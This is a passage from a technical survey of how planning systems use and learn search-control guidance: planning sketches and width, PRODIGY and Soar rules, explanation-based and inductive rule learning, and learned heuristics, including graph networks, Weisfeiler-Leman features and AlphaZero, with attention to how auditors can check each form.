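- **Delivery rule:** {H, n > 0} ↦ {not H, n decreases}

The left side of a rule is a condition on the current state, and the right side is the change to aim for. Any feature missing from the right side must keep its value. A general policy uses the same notation but requires a single action to make the change, whereas in a sketch the change may take many actions, which the planner finds by search. The planner looks for the nearest state that satisfies one of the rules, moves there without the option to backtrack, and starts again. With two packages, it runs four short searches, fetching and delivering one package and then the other.

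These searches are fast because they discard almost everything. The simplest version, IW(1), explores states in order of distance and drops each new state unless it makes some fact true for the first time in that search. IW(k) keeps a state if it makes some combination of up to k facts true for the first time. Such severe pruning would normally lose solutions, and the concept of width describes when it does not. A problem has width at most k if there is a chain of fact sets, with at most k facts in each, that meets three conditions:

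1. The first set is true at the start.
2. One more action can turn any shortest plan for a set into a shortest plan for the next set.
3. Any shortest plan for the last set is a shortest plan for the problem.

Fetching a package has width 1. The chain is the agent's position at each cell along the way, followed by the fact that it holds the package. Fetching and delivering in a single search has width 2, because after picking up the package the agent may have to walk back across cells the search has already visited. Its position there is not a new fact, so IW(1) drops those states. Only the pair "at this cell and holding the package" is new. The sketch avoids this by starting a new search after the pick-up.

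Auditors can prove two things about a sketch. The first is termination, which means that the planner cannot cycle endlessly through subgoals. *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (Drexler, Seipp and Geffner, 2021) describes a simple test that eliminates rules one by one. The delivery rule lowers n, and no rule raises n, so the planner can use the delivery rule only a finite number of times and the test removes it. None of the remaining rules makes H false, so the pick-up rule cannot repeat and the test removes it too. No rules are left, so the sketch terminates.

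The other property, bounded width, has to be shown by an argument about the domain, like the one above about the chain of cells. If both properties hold and the nearest subgoals are never dead ends, the planner solves every problem in the class in time on the order of *b·N*^(*f*+2*k*−1), where *N* is the number of possible facts, *b* the largest number of choices in a state, *f* the number of features and *k* the width. For Delivery the bound is *b·N*³.

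Drexler and colleagues wrote sketches for seven competition domains and proved that each has width 1 or 2. With these sketches, the planner solved all 285 problems, compared with 82 for a similar planner that tried to achieve one more goal at a time. LAMA solved 253 without any knowledge of the domains. Most of its failures were in two domains with dead ends. In one, Childsnack, a planner has to serve sandwiches to children, some of whom cannot eat gluten. If it gives gluten-free sandwiches to the other children, it may run out. The sketch prevents this by serving the allergic children first.

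The other domain, Floortile, shows that a short sketch can depend on a complicated feature. Robots paint a floor and can block their own access to unpainted tiles. The sketch's single rule is to paint another tile while keeping feature v true. Feature v is true exactly when the problem is still solvable, and defining it takes several lines of logic. Drexler and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, a feature that gives the exact distance to the goal, so that the single rule "reduce this number" would solve any domain. They exclude this case by limiting how much computation a feature may use.

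Whatever features they use, sketches of bounded width cannot solve every solvable problem of an NP-hard class unless P = NP, because they run in polynomial time. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write a related kind of policy, and they note the same limit for general policies that act without search.

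### Learning sketches from small problems

A year after the handwritten sketches, *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width* (Drexler, Seipp and Geffner, 2022) introduced a program that learns sketches. A person supplies the domain model, a set of small problems and a limit on the width. The program combines the domain's facts into hundreds of candidate features. A logic solver then looks for a sketch that works on the training problems and has the fewest rules and the simplest features. The program starts with one training problem and adds another only when the current sketch fails on it.

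With the limit set to 1, the program learned a sketch for all nine domains in the study. In eight of them it needed a single training problem with at most 96 states, and the solver took less than nine minutes. Childsnack needed three problems, about 63 hours and 122 GiB of memory. The test problems were much larger, with 30 in each domain:

| Domain | Learned sketch, width 1 | LAMA | Dual-BFWS |
|---|---|---|---|
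| Childsnack | 30 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Visitall | 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Six other domains, total | 180 | 180 | 180 |

Like LAMA, Dual-BFWS is a strong general planner that had not been trained on the domains beforehand. A suitable method can solve all nine domains in polynomial time, so the table provides little evidence about harder planning problems. It does show that a few small examples can be enough to learn guidance that works on far larger problems. Khardon's L2ACT had struggled to learn such guidance in the blocks world.

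The sketch planner's plans were sometimes poor. In Gripper, where a robot can carry two balls between rooms, the planner moved one at a time, and its plans were about three times as long as those of the other planners. In Childsnack, Spanner and Visitall, its plans were about half as long as theirs.

The learning program's guarantees cover only its training problems. But its output is short enough for people to analyze, and Drexler and colleagues then proved that several of the learned sketches never cycle and keep their width on every problem in the domain. The Childsnack sketch, for instance, has five rules, two of which apply only when no allergic child is still waiting. An auditor can check such a proof without knowing how the program found the rules.

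### Auditing the three forms

Methods are the most familiar form to read, since they resemble the operating procedures that organizations already write, but they can be long. Drexler and colleagues count 22 methods in an HTN description of Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain, and four rules in their sketch of it. They warn that such counts are not a fair comparison, and the sketch does leave more to search and to its features. LAMA's landmarks are readable facts, but LAMA builds a new graph of them for each problem, so no single document covers the whole domain.

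A method's ordering constraints hold in every plan that uses it, but it may be impossible to decide which problems the method covers. Landmarks are proved for one problem at a time, and LAMA can tolerate incorrect landmark orders because it never enforces them. Sketches offer the broadest guarantees, because a proof of termination and width applies to every problem in the class.

An auditor can trace each action in an HTN plan to a subtask, then to the method containing that subtask, and so on up to the original task. SHOP2 can also print a message whenever it enters or leaves a chosen method. However, the order of entries in a method can mislead an auditor, a problem similar to the one Clancey found in MYCIN. A method may list several preconditions, each with its own subtasks, and SHOP2 uses the first that holds. The third entry therefore applies only if the first two fail, but this condition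 isn't written in the entry itself. With a sketch, an auditor can trace each stretch of the plan to a rule, but the search chooses the individual steps. LAMA's choices are the hardest to trace because they depend on two heuristics and several queues.

**Editing.** Adding a method leaves all earlier plans possible and may allow new ones, whereas adding a TLPlan rule can only remove plans. SHOP2 may still return a different plan than before, since it normally stops at the first one it finds. LAMA has no domain guidance to edit, so an engineer can change only the domain model or the planner. A new sketch rule can trap the agent in a loop. For example, someone might add {H} ↦ {not H} to the Delivery sketch so that the agent may put a package down anywhere. After every pick-up, the nearest subgoal would then be to drop the package on the spot, so the agent would pick it up and drop it forever.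 The elimination test warns of this before anyone runs the planner. It removes the delivery rule but then can't remove any more, because the pick-up rule makes H true and the new rule makes it false again.

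## Rules for choosing goals and actions, written by hand or learned from solved problems

A sketch supplies subgoals and leaves the individual steps to search. In PRODIGY and Soar, two problem-solving systems of the 1980s, rules can guide every choice. People can write these rules, or the systems can learn them from problems they have worked on. Learning removes much of the work of writing rules, but the learned rules may be wrong or may take more time than they save.

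### PRODIGY's decisions

PRODIGY works backward. It picks a goal that is not yet true, finds an action that would achieve it, and treats that action's unmet preconditions as new goals. Once the preconditions of a chosen action hold, PRODIGY can apply the action to its internal description of the world. Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995), in *Integrating Planning and Learning*, list the decisions that come up along the way:

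1. Whether to apply an action that is ready or to keep working backward.
2. Which goal to work on next.
3. Which action to use for it.
4. Which objects to use in that action (the "bindings" of its variables).

A control rule is an if-then rule for one of these decisions. Its conditions can refer to the current state and to the planner's own progress, such as the goals still pending. A select rule keeps the options it names and discards all others, a reject rule discards the options it names, and a prefer rule only changes the order. PRODIGY applies matching select rules first, then reject rules, and then uses prefer rules to order the remaining options. If the prefer rules contradict each other, it uses general heuristics instead. Select and reject rules prune options, and Veloso and colleagues warn that using them carelessly can remove a solution.

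In one PRODIGY example, a drill press holds one part and one drill bit at a time. To make a hole, the machine first marks a spot with a spot drill and then drills with a twist drill. Suppose that parts 1 and 2 both need a hole, and that part 1 and the spot drill are already in the machine. When two parts need holes and one of them is in the machine, a prefer rule favors working on that one first, so PRODIGY takes the hole in part 1 as its goal. Only one action makes holes, so PRODIGY doesn't have to choose an action. Two twist drills are available, and without a rule for the bindings, PRODIGY tries one and keeps the other as an alternative.

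If the planner finishes one part before it starts the other, following the preference takes 12 actions and ignoring it takes 14, because part 1 has to come out of the machine and go back in later. But the shortest plan has 10 actions. It marks both parts before changing the bit and then drills part 2 first, so a hard rule that part 1 must come first would exclude it.

Veloso and colleagues also give a select rule that uses the spot drill already in the machine and discards all others. This treats all spot drills as identical. If an engineer later added spot drills of different sizes, the rule could discard the only one that fits.

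### Soar's preferences and impasses

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, present a system meant for every kind of problem, from puzzles to expert tasks. Its rules do not choose actions directly. Some rules propose actions, which Soar calls operators, and others create preferences among the proposals. All rules whose conditions hold fire in parallel, and a fixed procedure then works through the preferences. The current Soar manual gives the order:

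| Preference | Effect |
|---|---|
| require | Soar chooses this operator at once |
| acceptable | the operator becomes a candidate |
| prohibit, reject | the operator drops out |
| better, worse | any candidate worse than another drops out |
| best | if any candidate is "best", all others drop out |
| worst | the candidate drops out unless all are "worst" |
| indifferent | Soar picks among the remaining candidates, by default at random |

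The procedure ends early if only one candidate remains. In the manual's example, blocks A, B and C start on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six moves are possible. The manual's program treats them all as equally good and picks one at random.

Suppose a programmer replaces this indifference with two rules. The first rejects every move that does not put a block in its final place, which leaves moving B onto C and moving A onto B. The second marks the lower placement as better than the higher one, so Soar moves B onto C.

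Without the second rule, Soar would have two candidates and no basis for choosing between them, which the manual calls a tie impasse. If someone instead added a third rule that ranked A onto B above the other candidate, the rules would rank each candidate below the other. Soar would then eliminate both and reach a conflict impasse. Soar also reaches an impasse when it has no candidates, when it has chosen an operator but has no rules for carrying it out, or when two operators are both required.

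When Soar reaches an impasse, it sets up a subgoal to find the missing knowledge and works on it with the same operators and preferences it uses for other goals. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) contrasts this with AI systems that choose at random or cannot proceed when they lack knowledge. To break the tie between the two moves, a Soar program can simulate both. It finds that moving B onto C first leaves only one more move to the goal, while moving A onto B first means taking A off again before moving B. The program then adds the missing preference and makes the original decision.

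Gaps in the guidance are easier to find in Soar than in PRODIGY. When two of PRODIGY's prefer rules contradict each other, PRODIGY uses its heuristics to choose and continues the search. In Soar, the same contradiction produces an impasse that lists the names of the conflicting operators, which an auditor can look up.

### Learning from an explanation

PRODIGY's main learning method is explanation-based learning. The learner uses the domain model to explain why a single decision turned out well or badly, then turns the explanation into a rule. Inductive learning instead looks for what many examples have in common. The article *Explanation-based learning* calls the first approach "knowledge-intensive" and the second "knowledge-poor".

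The three-block problem with C on A provides an example. Suppose PRODIGY works on A on B first and later has to undo it. A rule comes out of this in two steps:

- **Explain.** The only action that puts B on C is stacking, which requires the hand to hold B. The hand can pick up B only if B is clear. B is not clear while A is on it, so A has to come off.
- **Generalize.** The explanation would be the same for any three blocks, and it never mentions that C is on A. The learner replaces the names with variables and keeps only the facts that the explanation used.

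Under the resulting rule, the planner prefers on(y,z) when on(x,y) and on(y,z) are both still to be achieved. This is the familiar advice to put B on C before putting A on B, which the learner derived from the preconditions of the hand's actions.

Steven Minton built this part of PRODIGY for his doctoral thesis, which became a book. *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of the book, lists four outcomes that the system can explain. The system learns a prefer rule from a success, a reject rule from a failure, and a select rule when all options but one fail. When achieving one goal undoes another, as in the example, it learns only a prefer rule, because such interference is unavoidable in some problems.

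Each learned rule follows from the domain model by a chain of steps that justifies it. An auditor who has the chain can check every step and see which preconditions the rule depends on. Zito-Wolf notes that the method produces the most general rule that the structure of the explanation supports. The method can only produce rules that the underlying theory already implies.

The theory that Minton and Carbonell use to explain outcomes in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* covers both the domain and PRODIGY itself. A rule may therefore need rechecking when the planner changes, even if the domain stays the same. PRODIGY's first version finished one goal before starting the next, while the version that Veloso and colleagues describe can switch between goals. Switching between goals makes the ten-action plan in the drill-press example possible.

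PRODIGY also simplifies its rules after learning them, partly with domain-specific transformations. If one of these transformations is wrong, the final rule can be wrong even if the original explanation was sound.

Some outcomes have no explanation that the learner could use. Planners often abandon a branch when it reaches a length limit. The tutorial slide *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL* points out that this gives the learner nothing to analyze, since reaching the limit does not prove that the branch contains no solution. The learner also cannot use the domain model to explain why one working plan is better than another, because the model contains no measure of plan quality. To learn about quality, Veloso and colleagues added a module that takes a separate scoring function and can prompt an expert for a better plan. The module checks that the expert's plan works and scores higher,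 then learns rules from the decisions where the two plans differ, so the scoring function limits how good the rules can be.

### Chunking

Soar learns in a similar way but does not need a separate step to build an explanation. When work on an impasse produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it and collects the facts those rules used that already existed before the impasse. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, called a "chunk", and the result becomes its action. Soar also replaces specific objects in the chunk with variables.

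In the tie between moving A onto B and moving B onto C, Soar came to prefer B onto C. The chunk would be roughly the rule that if moving x onto y and moving y onto z are both candidates, and the goal has x on y and y on z, then moving y onto z is better. The next time this choice arises with three blocks, the chunk fires and no tie occurs. This is nearly the rule that PRODIGY derived, but Soar learned it by simulating two moves and recording what the simulation depended on.

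Any impasse can lead to a chunk, so Soar can also learn to propose operators or to carry them out. According to Laird and colleagues, chunking worked on every task they gave Soar. The largest task reproduced about a quarter of the functions of R1, an industrial expert system that configured computers. In some tasks, a chunk learned early in a problem helped later in the same problem.

A chunk is justified by the trace it was built from, so an error in any rule on the trace passes into the chunk. The trace can also be incomplete. For example, Soar may choose a move partly because it has found no objection to it. No fact represents the absence of an objection, so the trace may contain nothing to turn into a condition, and the chunk will then fire even when there is an objection. In 1986 Laird and colleagues listed recovery from such overgeneral chunks among the abilities Soar still lacked.

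### When the domain model is wrong

Explanation-based learning needs a complete and correct domain model, because any error in the model can cause errors in the learned rules. Rules learned from failures are particularly sensitive to actions missing from the model.

*Using Multi-Strategy Learning to Improve Planning Efficiency and Quality* (Estlin, 1998) describes a planner that has to get a package from Austin to Chicago. The planner may first try to unload the package from a truck in Chicago and search for some time before this fails, because the truck is in Austin and the only action for moving trucks keeps them within one city. A learner could turn this explanation into a reject rule that prevents the planner from using a truck from another city to bring a package to its destination.

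Suppose the company starts sending trucks between cities by rail, and an engineer adds this action to the domain model. The planner could now use the Austin truck, but the old rule still discards that option. If no plane is available, the planner will report that the problem has no solution. As with TLPlan's good-tower rule, a change to the domain has made a sound rule wrong. Here, though, the justification shows which step no longer holds, namely the claim that no action moves a truck to another city.

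Adding an action to the model can break a proof of failure, which has to cover every action, but not a proof of success, which shows only that a particular sequence works. An engineer who adds an action should therefore recheck all the reject rules, which is much easier if the system has stored the proofs. Changing an existing action can break either kind of proof.

### The utility problem

Correct rules, like macro-actions, can cost a planner more time than they save. Minton therefore kept a rule only if its utility was positive:

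utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost

The saving is the search time the rule avoids each time it applies. The frequency is the share of tests in which it applies, and the matching cost is the time each test takes. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, applies at 5% of decisions, and takes 12 milliseconds to test at each decision. Its utility is 200 × 0.05 − 12 = −2, so the planner loses 2 milliseconds per decision. The rule would break even if it applied at 6% of decisions, or if simplifying its conditions cut the matching time to 10 milliseconds.

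PRODIGY simplified each new rule, monitored it on further problems, and dropped it if using it took more time than it was estimated to save. Zito-Wolf reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. Minton tested it on several hundred problems from three domains: stacking blocks, a robot moving among rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. The learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, close to the speedup from hand-written rules. Both simplifying the rules and dropping those that didn't save time turned out to be essential.

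An improvement by a factor of two or three is modest, because the advantage of using rules should grow quickly with the size of the problem. If rules reduced the number of options at each step from three to two, the search would shrink by a factor of about 58 over ten steps and about 3,300 over twenty. Zito-Wolf found no clear sign of such growth in Minton's data. The results also depended on the training problems. Minton presented them in order of increasing difficulty, because simple problems tended to produce more useful explanations.

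Most of the useful rules came from failures and goal interactions, and few from successes. Oren Etzioni offers a reason in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, arguing that the method depends on finding nonrecursive explanations, which do not repeat the same kind of step. Explaining why the hand cannot lift B while A is on it involves a single obstacle. But explaining how the hand cleared a block with three others on top repeats one step three times, and the resulting rule may fit only stacks of exactly that height. Such a rule has more conditions to match and applies less often, which worsens both parts of the formula.

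Etzioni also built STATIC, a program that derives control rules from the domain model without using training problems. According to Veloso and colleagues, it ran considerably faster than Minton's learner and usually found better rules, although it missed some that could be learned only from experience. This suggests that much of what PRODIGY learned was already implicit in the domain model. A later program, DYNAMIC, used training problems to decide where a rule was needed and STATIC's analysis to derive the rule.

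Another weakness of Minton's formula is that it scores each rule separately. Suppose two rules detect the same bad option in different ways. Each applies at 10% of decisions, saves 200 milliseconds when it does, and takes 12 milliseconds to match, so each has a utility of +8 by itself. If the planner always tests both, it still saves only 20 milliseconds per decision on average but takes 24 to match them, a net loss of 4. The paper *COMPOSER* therefore defines a rule's utility relative to the planner that will use it, including the rules it already has. Its system adds a rule only when the rule is very likely to improve that planner. The same paper criticizes PRODIGY for estimating some properties of the problem distribution from a single example.

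Matching caused two problems in Soar. The first was that a single chunk could take so long to match that learning it slowed the whole system. Researchers called these expensive chunks. If a chunk checks for a route of ten roads, and three roads leave every town, the matcher may have to examine 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, partial routes to find out whether the chunk applies. One remedy was to allow each attribute of an object only one value, so that the matcher has only one path to follow. This makes matching fast, but the programmer has to describe sets, such as all the roads from a town, less directly.

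The second problem was that the average matching time grew with the number of chunks, even if each one was quick to match. Removing slow chunks does not solve this, so the system also needs a matching algorithm that does not slow down much as rules accumulate.

### Learning from examples

Inductive learning does not require a proof. In 1999, Huang, Selman and Kautz added hand-written control rules to the planner Blackbox. Their 2000 paper, *Learning Declarative Control Rules for Constraint-Based Planning*, describes a program that learns such rules from Blackbox's own plans. The program treats an action as probably right if it appears in an optimal plan, and as probably wrong if it was possible but does not appear.

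In one training problem, packages at airports in cities A and B have to reach a post office in city C. A single plane collects both and unloads them in C. On four earlier occasions, the plane could have unloaded a package in A or B but did not. These are the positive examples for a rule about when not to unload, and the two unloadings in C are the negative examples. The program starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds them one at a time. It scores the candidates by (*p* + 1)/(*p* + *n* + 2), where *p* and *n* are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule still covers. The initial rule covers all six examples and scores 5/8. The final rule is not to unload a package at an airport if the package's destination is in another city. It covers all four positive examples and neither negative one, so it scores 5/6.

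The program used between 2 and 10 training problems per domain, took at most about two minutes to learn, and produced between 3 and 17 rules. These are some of the solution times in seconds:

| Problem | Blackbox | Blackbox with learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| grid-c | 2,132 | 37 |
| gripper-p03 | over 7,200 | 7 |
| logistics-e | 3,522 | 291 |
| logistics-p07 | 1,522 | 32 |
| mystery-p13 | 161 | 12 |
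| tireworld-b | 61 | 28 |

The learned rules could also lead to shorter plans. For logistics-p07, Blackbox with the learned rules found a plan with 46 actions, while the shortest plan from the 1998 competition had 112. In the logistics domain, the program rediscovered all of TLPlan's reject rules that depend only on the starting state and the goal, but it missed some that also depend on the current state. The missing rules may partly explain why planning with the hand-written rules was still faster on logistics-e, at 60 seconds.

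Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not necessarily follow from the domain model, and that too small a training set could produce rules that exclude every solution. This did not happen in their tests, but the unloading rule shows how it could. In the training problem, one plane could reach every city. If each plane served only some of the cities, a package might have to change planes at a hub, and the rule would forbid unloading it there. An explanation-based learner would not have derived this rule from a proof of failure, because unloading a package early wastes time but doesn't make the goal unreachable. Induction can produce useful rules of this kind, but it does not record the conditions that make them safe. The program partly compensates by testing old rules against each new plan and discarding any that the plan violates.

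Estlin's system, SCOPE, combines the two approaches by using explanations of solved problems to narrow down the conditions that might matter, then using induction to choose among them. It learned rules for UCPOP, a planner that commits to an order of actions only when necessary. Estlin trained SCOPE on up to 100 problems in logistics and 150 in the blocks world, all with optimal or near-optimal solutions, and it learned about 20 rules in each domain. With these rules, UCPOP was 8 times faster in logistics and 23 times faster in the blocks world, and the average logistics plan shrank from 35 steps to 25.

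SCOPE's rules also helped with problems larger than those in training. After training on problems with three packages, the planner solved 85% of problems with 20 packages within the time limit, up from 30%. With 50 packages, it solved 24%, up from none. Learning was slow, and Estlin calculates that the planner would have to solve at least 1,300 logistics problems before the rules saved as much time as training took.

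The trained planner was no longer complete. It usually solved between 97% and 100% of the test problems that the original planner could solve. Estlin ran the original planner whenever the trained one failed, and the reported times include both attempts.

Fernández, Aler and Borrajo (2004), in *Using Previous Experience for Learning Planning Control Knowledge*, had much less success with two learners for PRODIGY. HAMLET derives rules from explanations and then refines them with further examples. EvoCK starts with a population of rule sets, changes and recombines them at random, and keeps those that work best. Both trained on 400 small logistics problems and 200 from Depots, the domain that combines deliveries with stacking. The test problems had up to five goals and a limit of 15 seconds:

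| Rules used by PRODIGY | Logistics solved | Number of rules | Depots solved | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21% | – | 12% | – |
| HAMLET | 36% | 32 | 0% | 4 |
| EvoCK | 33% | 7 | 52% | 2 |
| hand-written | 100% | 37 | 55% | 5 |

HAMLET's four rules for Depots were worse than no rules. Fernández and colleagues explain that PRODIGY could not search any of the training problems completely, and HAMLET needs a complete search to distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Learning from a planner's own experience is generally difficult in this way, because the planner produces the least to learn from in the domains where guidance would help most. When HAMLET could use solutions from the planner FF, it reached 43% in Depots.

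The learners could also make good rules worse. Given the expert's logistics rules, which solved every problem, EvoCK produced rules that solved 83% and HAMLET produced rules that solved 88%. The study also gives a rare estimate of how long it takes to write rules by hand, which was about eight hours for Depots. The time for the logistics rules is harder to estimate because the expert had worked with that domain for about ten years.

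### From hard rules to weights

When a planner treats induced rules as final, the risk of losing the solution grows with the length of the plan. Suppose reject rules wrongly remove the right option at 1% of decisions, the mistakes are independent, and only one path leads to the goal. The chance that the rules leave that path available is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, for a plan with 50 decisions, and 13% for a plan with 200. Rules that almost never fail on small training problems can therefore fail on most large ones. Real problems usually have more than one solution, which reduces the risk, but similar problems also tend to trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

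SCOPE partly allows for this. If a rule excludes all the wrong decisions in the training data, the planner treats its choice as final. Otherwise, the planner can backtrack and try another option.

In 2008, Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan learned policies and heuristics from solved problems in each domain to guide planners that search forward from the starting state. The policies were ordered lists of rules, and the heuristics were weighted sums. Whenever the search expands a state, the planner follows the policy for a number of steps and adds the states it passes through to the list of states to explore. A good policy takes the search most of the way to the goal. The ordinary options stay on the list, so the planner can still use them if a bad policy wastes some time. With this guidance, their planners outperformed the best non-learning planners in many competition domains.

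A hard rule either removes an option or has no effect, so a planner with a rule that is right 90% of the time must either accept the rule's mistakes or do without it. As a weighted preference, the same rule can make an option less attractive by an amount that reflects the rule's reliability, and other evidence can outweigh it. Training can then correct the rule by adjusting its weight.

In later versions of Soar, a rule can express a preference by attaching a number to an operator. Laird describes this number as the expected future reward of choosing the operator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it after each outcome. If several rules give numbers for the same operator, Soar adds or averages them, depending on a setting. Soar uses the numbers only to choose among operators that have passed all the earlier steps of the procedure, so a prohibited operator stays excluded however high its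 number is.

An auditor can still read each rule's conditions and list the numbers behind a decision. But a number such as 0.3 has no derivation that the auditor could check the way they could check PRODIGY's explanations. It summarizes past outcomes and may be wrong if the new problems differ from the earlier ones. Edits also become harder to predict. Lowering one number from 0.3 to 0.2 changes nothing where one operator is far ahead but can reverse the choice where two totals are close, and the auditor can't tell from the rule's text where they are close.

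## Guidance learned as heuristics and policies in neural networks

A neural network computes its output from a description of the state and the goal, using thousands or millions of weights. Unlike the learned numbers in later versions of Soar, these weights don't belong to rules that a person can read. Planning researchers train some networks as heuristics, which guide a search that chooses the actions, and others as policies, which choose the next action directly.

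### Training a heuristic

The training data usually comes from small problems that an ordinary planner can solve optimally. Each state along an optimal plan is labeled with the number of steps that remain. The three-block problem with C on A has a six-step plan, so it yields seven examples, labeled 6 down to 0. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the labels.

A learner's performance depends heavily on how its input represents the state. In *Towards learning domain-independent planning heuristics*, Gomoluch, Alrajeh and colleagues (2017) trained heuristics on 3,956 states from 280 problems. The results were disappointing when the input contained only simple features, such as the number of unsatisfied goals. In a delivery domain, the learned heuristics essentially reproduced that number, which was faster to compute directly. Adding features from the planner FF's heuristic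 helped a great deal.

Most recent systems represent the state as a graph, which can hold any number of objects. *Return to Tradition* (Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2024) uses one node for each object, each fact and each part of the goal. An edge joins each fact to each object in it, and its label gives the object's position in the fact, so that on(C,A) differs from on(A,C). Each fact node is also marked "achieved goal", "goal not yet achieved" or "not part of the goal". The three-block start becomes a graph with 11 nodes and 10 edges.

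A graph neural network attaches a list of numbers to every node and updates the lists in rounds. In each round, it computes a node's new list from the node's old list and its neighbors' lists. After the last round, it combines all the lists into one estimate. It uses the same weights for every node, so a network trained on 10 blocks can also run on 500.

The estimates then guide a best-first search, which keeps an open list of states it has reached but not yet expanded. At each step it takes the state with the lowest score, generates its successors and adds them to the list. If *g* is the cost so far and *h* the estimate, greedy best-first search uses *h* as the score, A\* uses *g* + *h*, and weighted A\* uses *g* + *wh* with *w* greater than 1. With a larger *w*, the search often finds a plan sooner, but the plan may be longer.

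A planner can also keep a separate open list for each of several heuristics. In *Learning Heuristic Selection with Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Speck, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2020) trained a policy that decides at every step which list to use. This policy is a learned counterpart of the meta-rules in expert systems.

### Linear models over graph features

Chen and colleagues replaced the graph network with a much simpler procedure, the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm. Every node starts with a color for its type. In each round, a node's new color depends on its old color, its neighbors' colors, and the labels of the edges connecting them. In the three-block start, all the blocks begin with the same color but have three different colors after one round because, for example, B is clear and on the table, while C is clear and on another block.

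Each color defines a feature, the number of times it occurs, and the heuristic is a weighted sum of these counts:

*h*(*s*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*s*)

Chen and colleagues tested several learners on 900 problems in ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The two linear models below differ only in how they fit the weights:

| Guidance | Problems solved | Learned parameters per domain | Average training time |
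|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian process | 502 | 108 to 23,202 | 3.8 s |
| Linear, support vector | 491 | 108 to 23,202 | 0.2 s |
| Best graph network | 413 | 54,529 to 74,561 | 77 s |
| FF's heuristic | 430 | none | none |
| LAMA | 557 | none | none |

The linear models were the first learned heuristics to beat the FF heuristic in total coverage, and they were trained on CPUs, while the graph networks used GPUs. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026) uses the same features because they allow such lightweight models.

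An auditor can list the weights of a linear model and work out what each color means. In the blocks world, one group of four features counts the blocks that are correctly on the table with the correct block on top. Their weights add up to −1.76, so each such block lowers the estimated distance by 1.76 steps, which makes sense because these blocks never have to move. But the model has 10,444 features, and the finite training set leaves some of their meanings unsettled. If, in every training state, a block is correctly on the table exactly when it also has the right block on top, the two features always have equal counts. An auditor then cannot tell from the data which one matters, and their counts may differ on a new problem.

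In *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, Chen (2025) compared 1,152 settings of this method in about a million planning runs. The best overall setting used the basic algorithm with a single round of coloring and solved 447 of the 900 problems within a minute each, compared with 398 for the original four-round setting. More expressive features took longer to compute, which left time to evaluate fewer states. Chen also found no strong correlation between planning performance and any measure taken during training, including how well the model fit its data.

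### Distinctions the networks cannot make

Chen and colleagues prove that a graph network of this kind can tell two problems apart only if the coloring procedure can. In essence, their example of a pair that defeats both involves two people who each hold one letter. The only action delivers a letter to the person named on it, and the goal is for each person to have delivered a letter to the other. This takes two actions if each letter bears the other person's name, but is impossible if each letter bears its holder's name. In both cases, each person has one letter to send and one to receive, so the colors match in every round. The network therefore gives both states the same estimate, however it is trained.

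The number of rounds also limits how far information can travel. In this encoding, a road is a fact between two places, so crossing it takes two edges, and four rounds carry information across only two roads. Chen and colleagues say this is why their models did worse in domains with maps.

A more powerful procedure colors pairs of nodes instead of single nodes, but when Chen and colleagues used a practical version of it, the number of solved problems fell from 491 to 328. The extra features took longer to compute and led to overfitting on the training problems.

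### AlphaZero's selection formula

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its single network outputs a value, which estimates the result of the game from a given position, and a policy, which assigns a probability to each legal move. Descriptions of AlphaZero often treat the two as separate networks.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs many simulations from the current position. In a position *s* that is already in its search tree, a simulation follows the move *a* with the highest value of

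*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*,*a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

- *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move.
- *P*(*s*,*a*) is the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search.
- *N*(*s*) is the number of earlier simulations that chose a move in this position.
- *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of those that chose this particular move.
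- *c* sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for exploration. In AlphaZero it grows slowly with *N*(*s*).

When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages of all the moves along the path. In a match, it then plays the move that the most simulations chose. Suppose that *c* is 1 and that 100 simulations have produced these figures:

| Move | *Q* | *P* | *N*(*s*,*a*) | Bonus | Total |
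|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | 0.50 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| rook | 0.45 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| pawn | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The next simulation tries the rook move. The knight move has a better average, but after 80 visits its bonus has almost disappeared.

The two outputs correspond to the first two forms of control knowledge on Rich and Knight's list. The value network supplies a learned preference among states, and the policy network supplies a learned choice of action, though the formula treats that choice only as a preference. The bonus of an untried move grows with √*N*(*s*), so any move with a probability above zero would eventually be tried. In practice, the number of simulations is limited. After 800 simulations, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of only about 0.003, so a strong enough preference works much like a pruning rule.

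During training, the policy network learns to match the share of search simulations that each move received, and the value network learns to predict the final result. The policy network therefore learns to produce immediately what previously required a search. Soar's chunking has a similar effect, but it produces rules whose conditions an auditor can read.

### What the search preserves

Like any preference, a learned heuristic only changes the order of the search. A bad one can waste hours, but any plan the planner returns is still valid in the domain model. As Chen notes, the search also remains complete when the number of states is finite.

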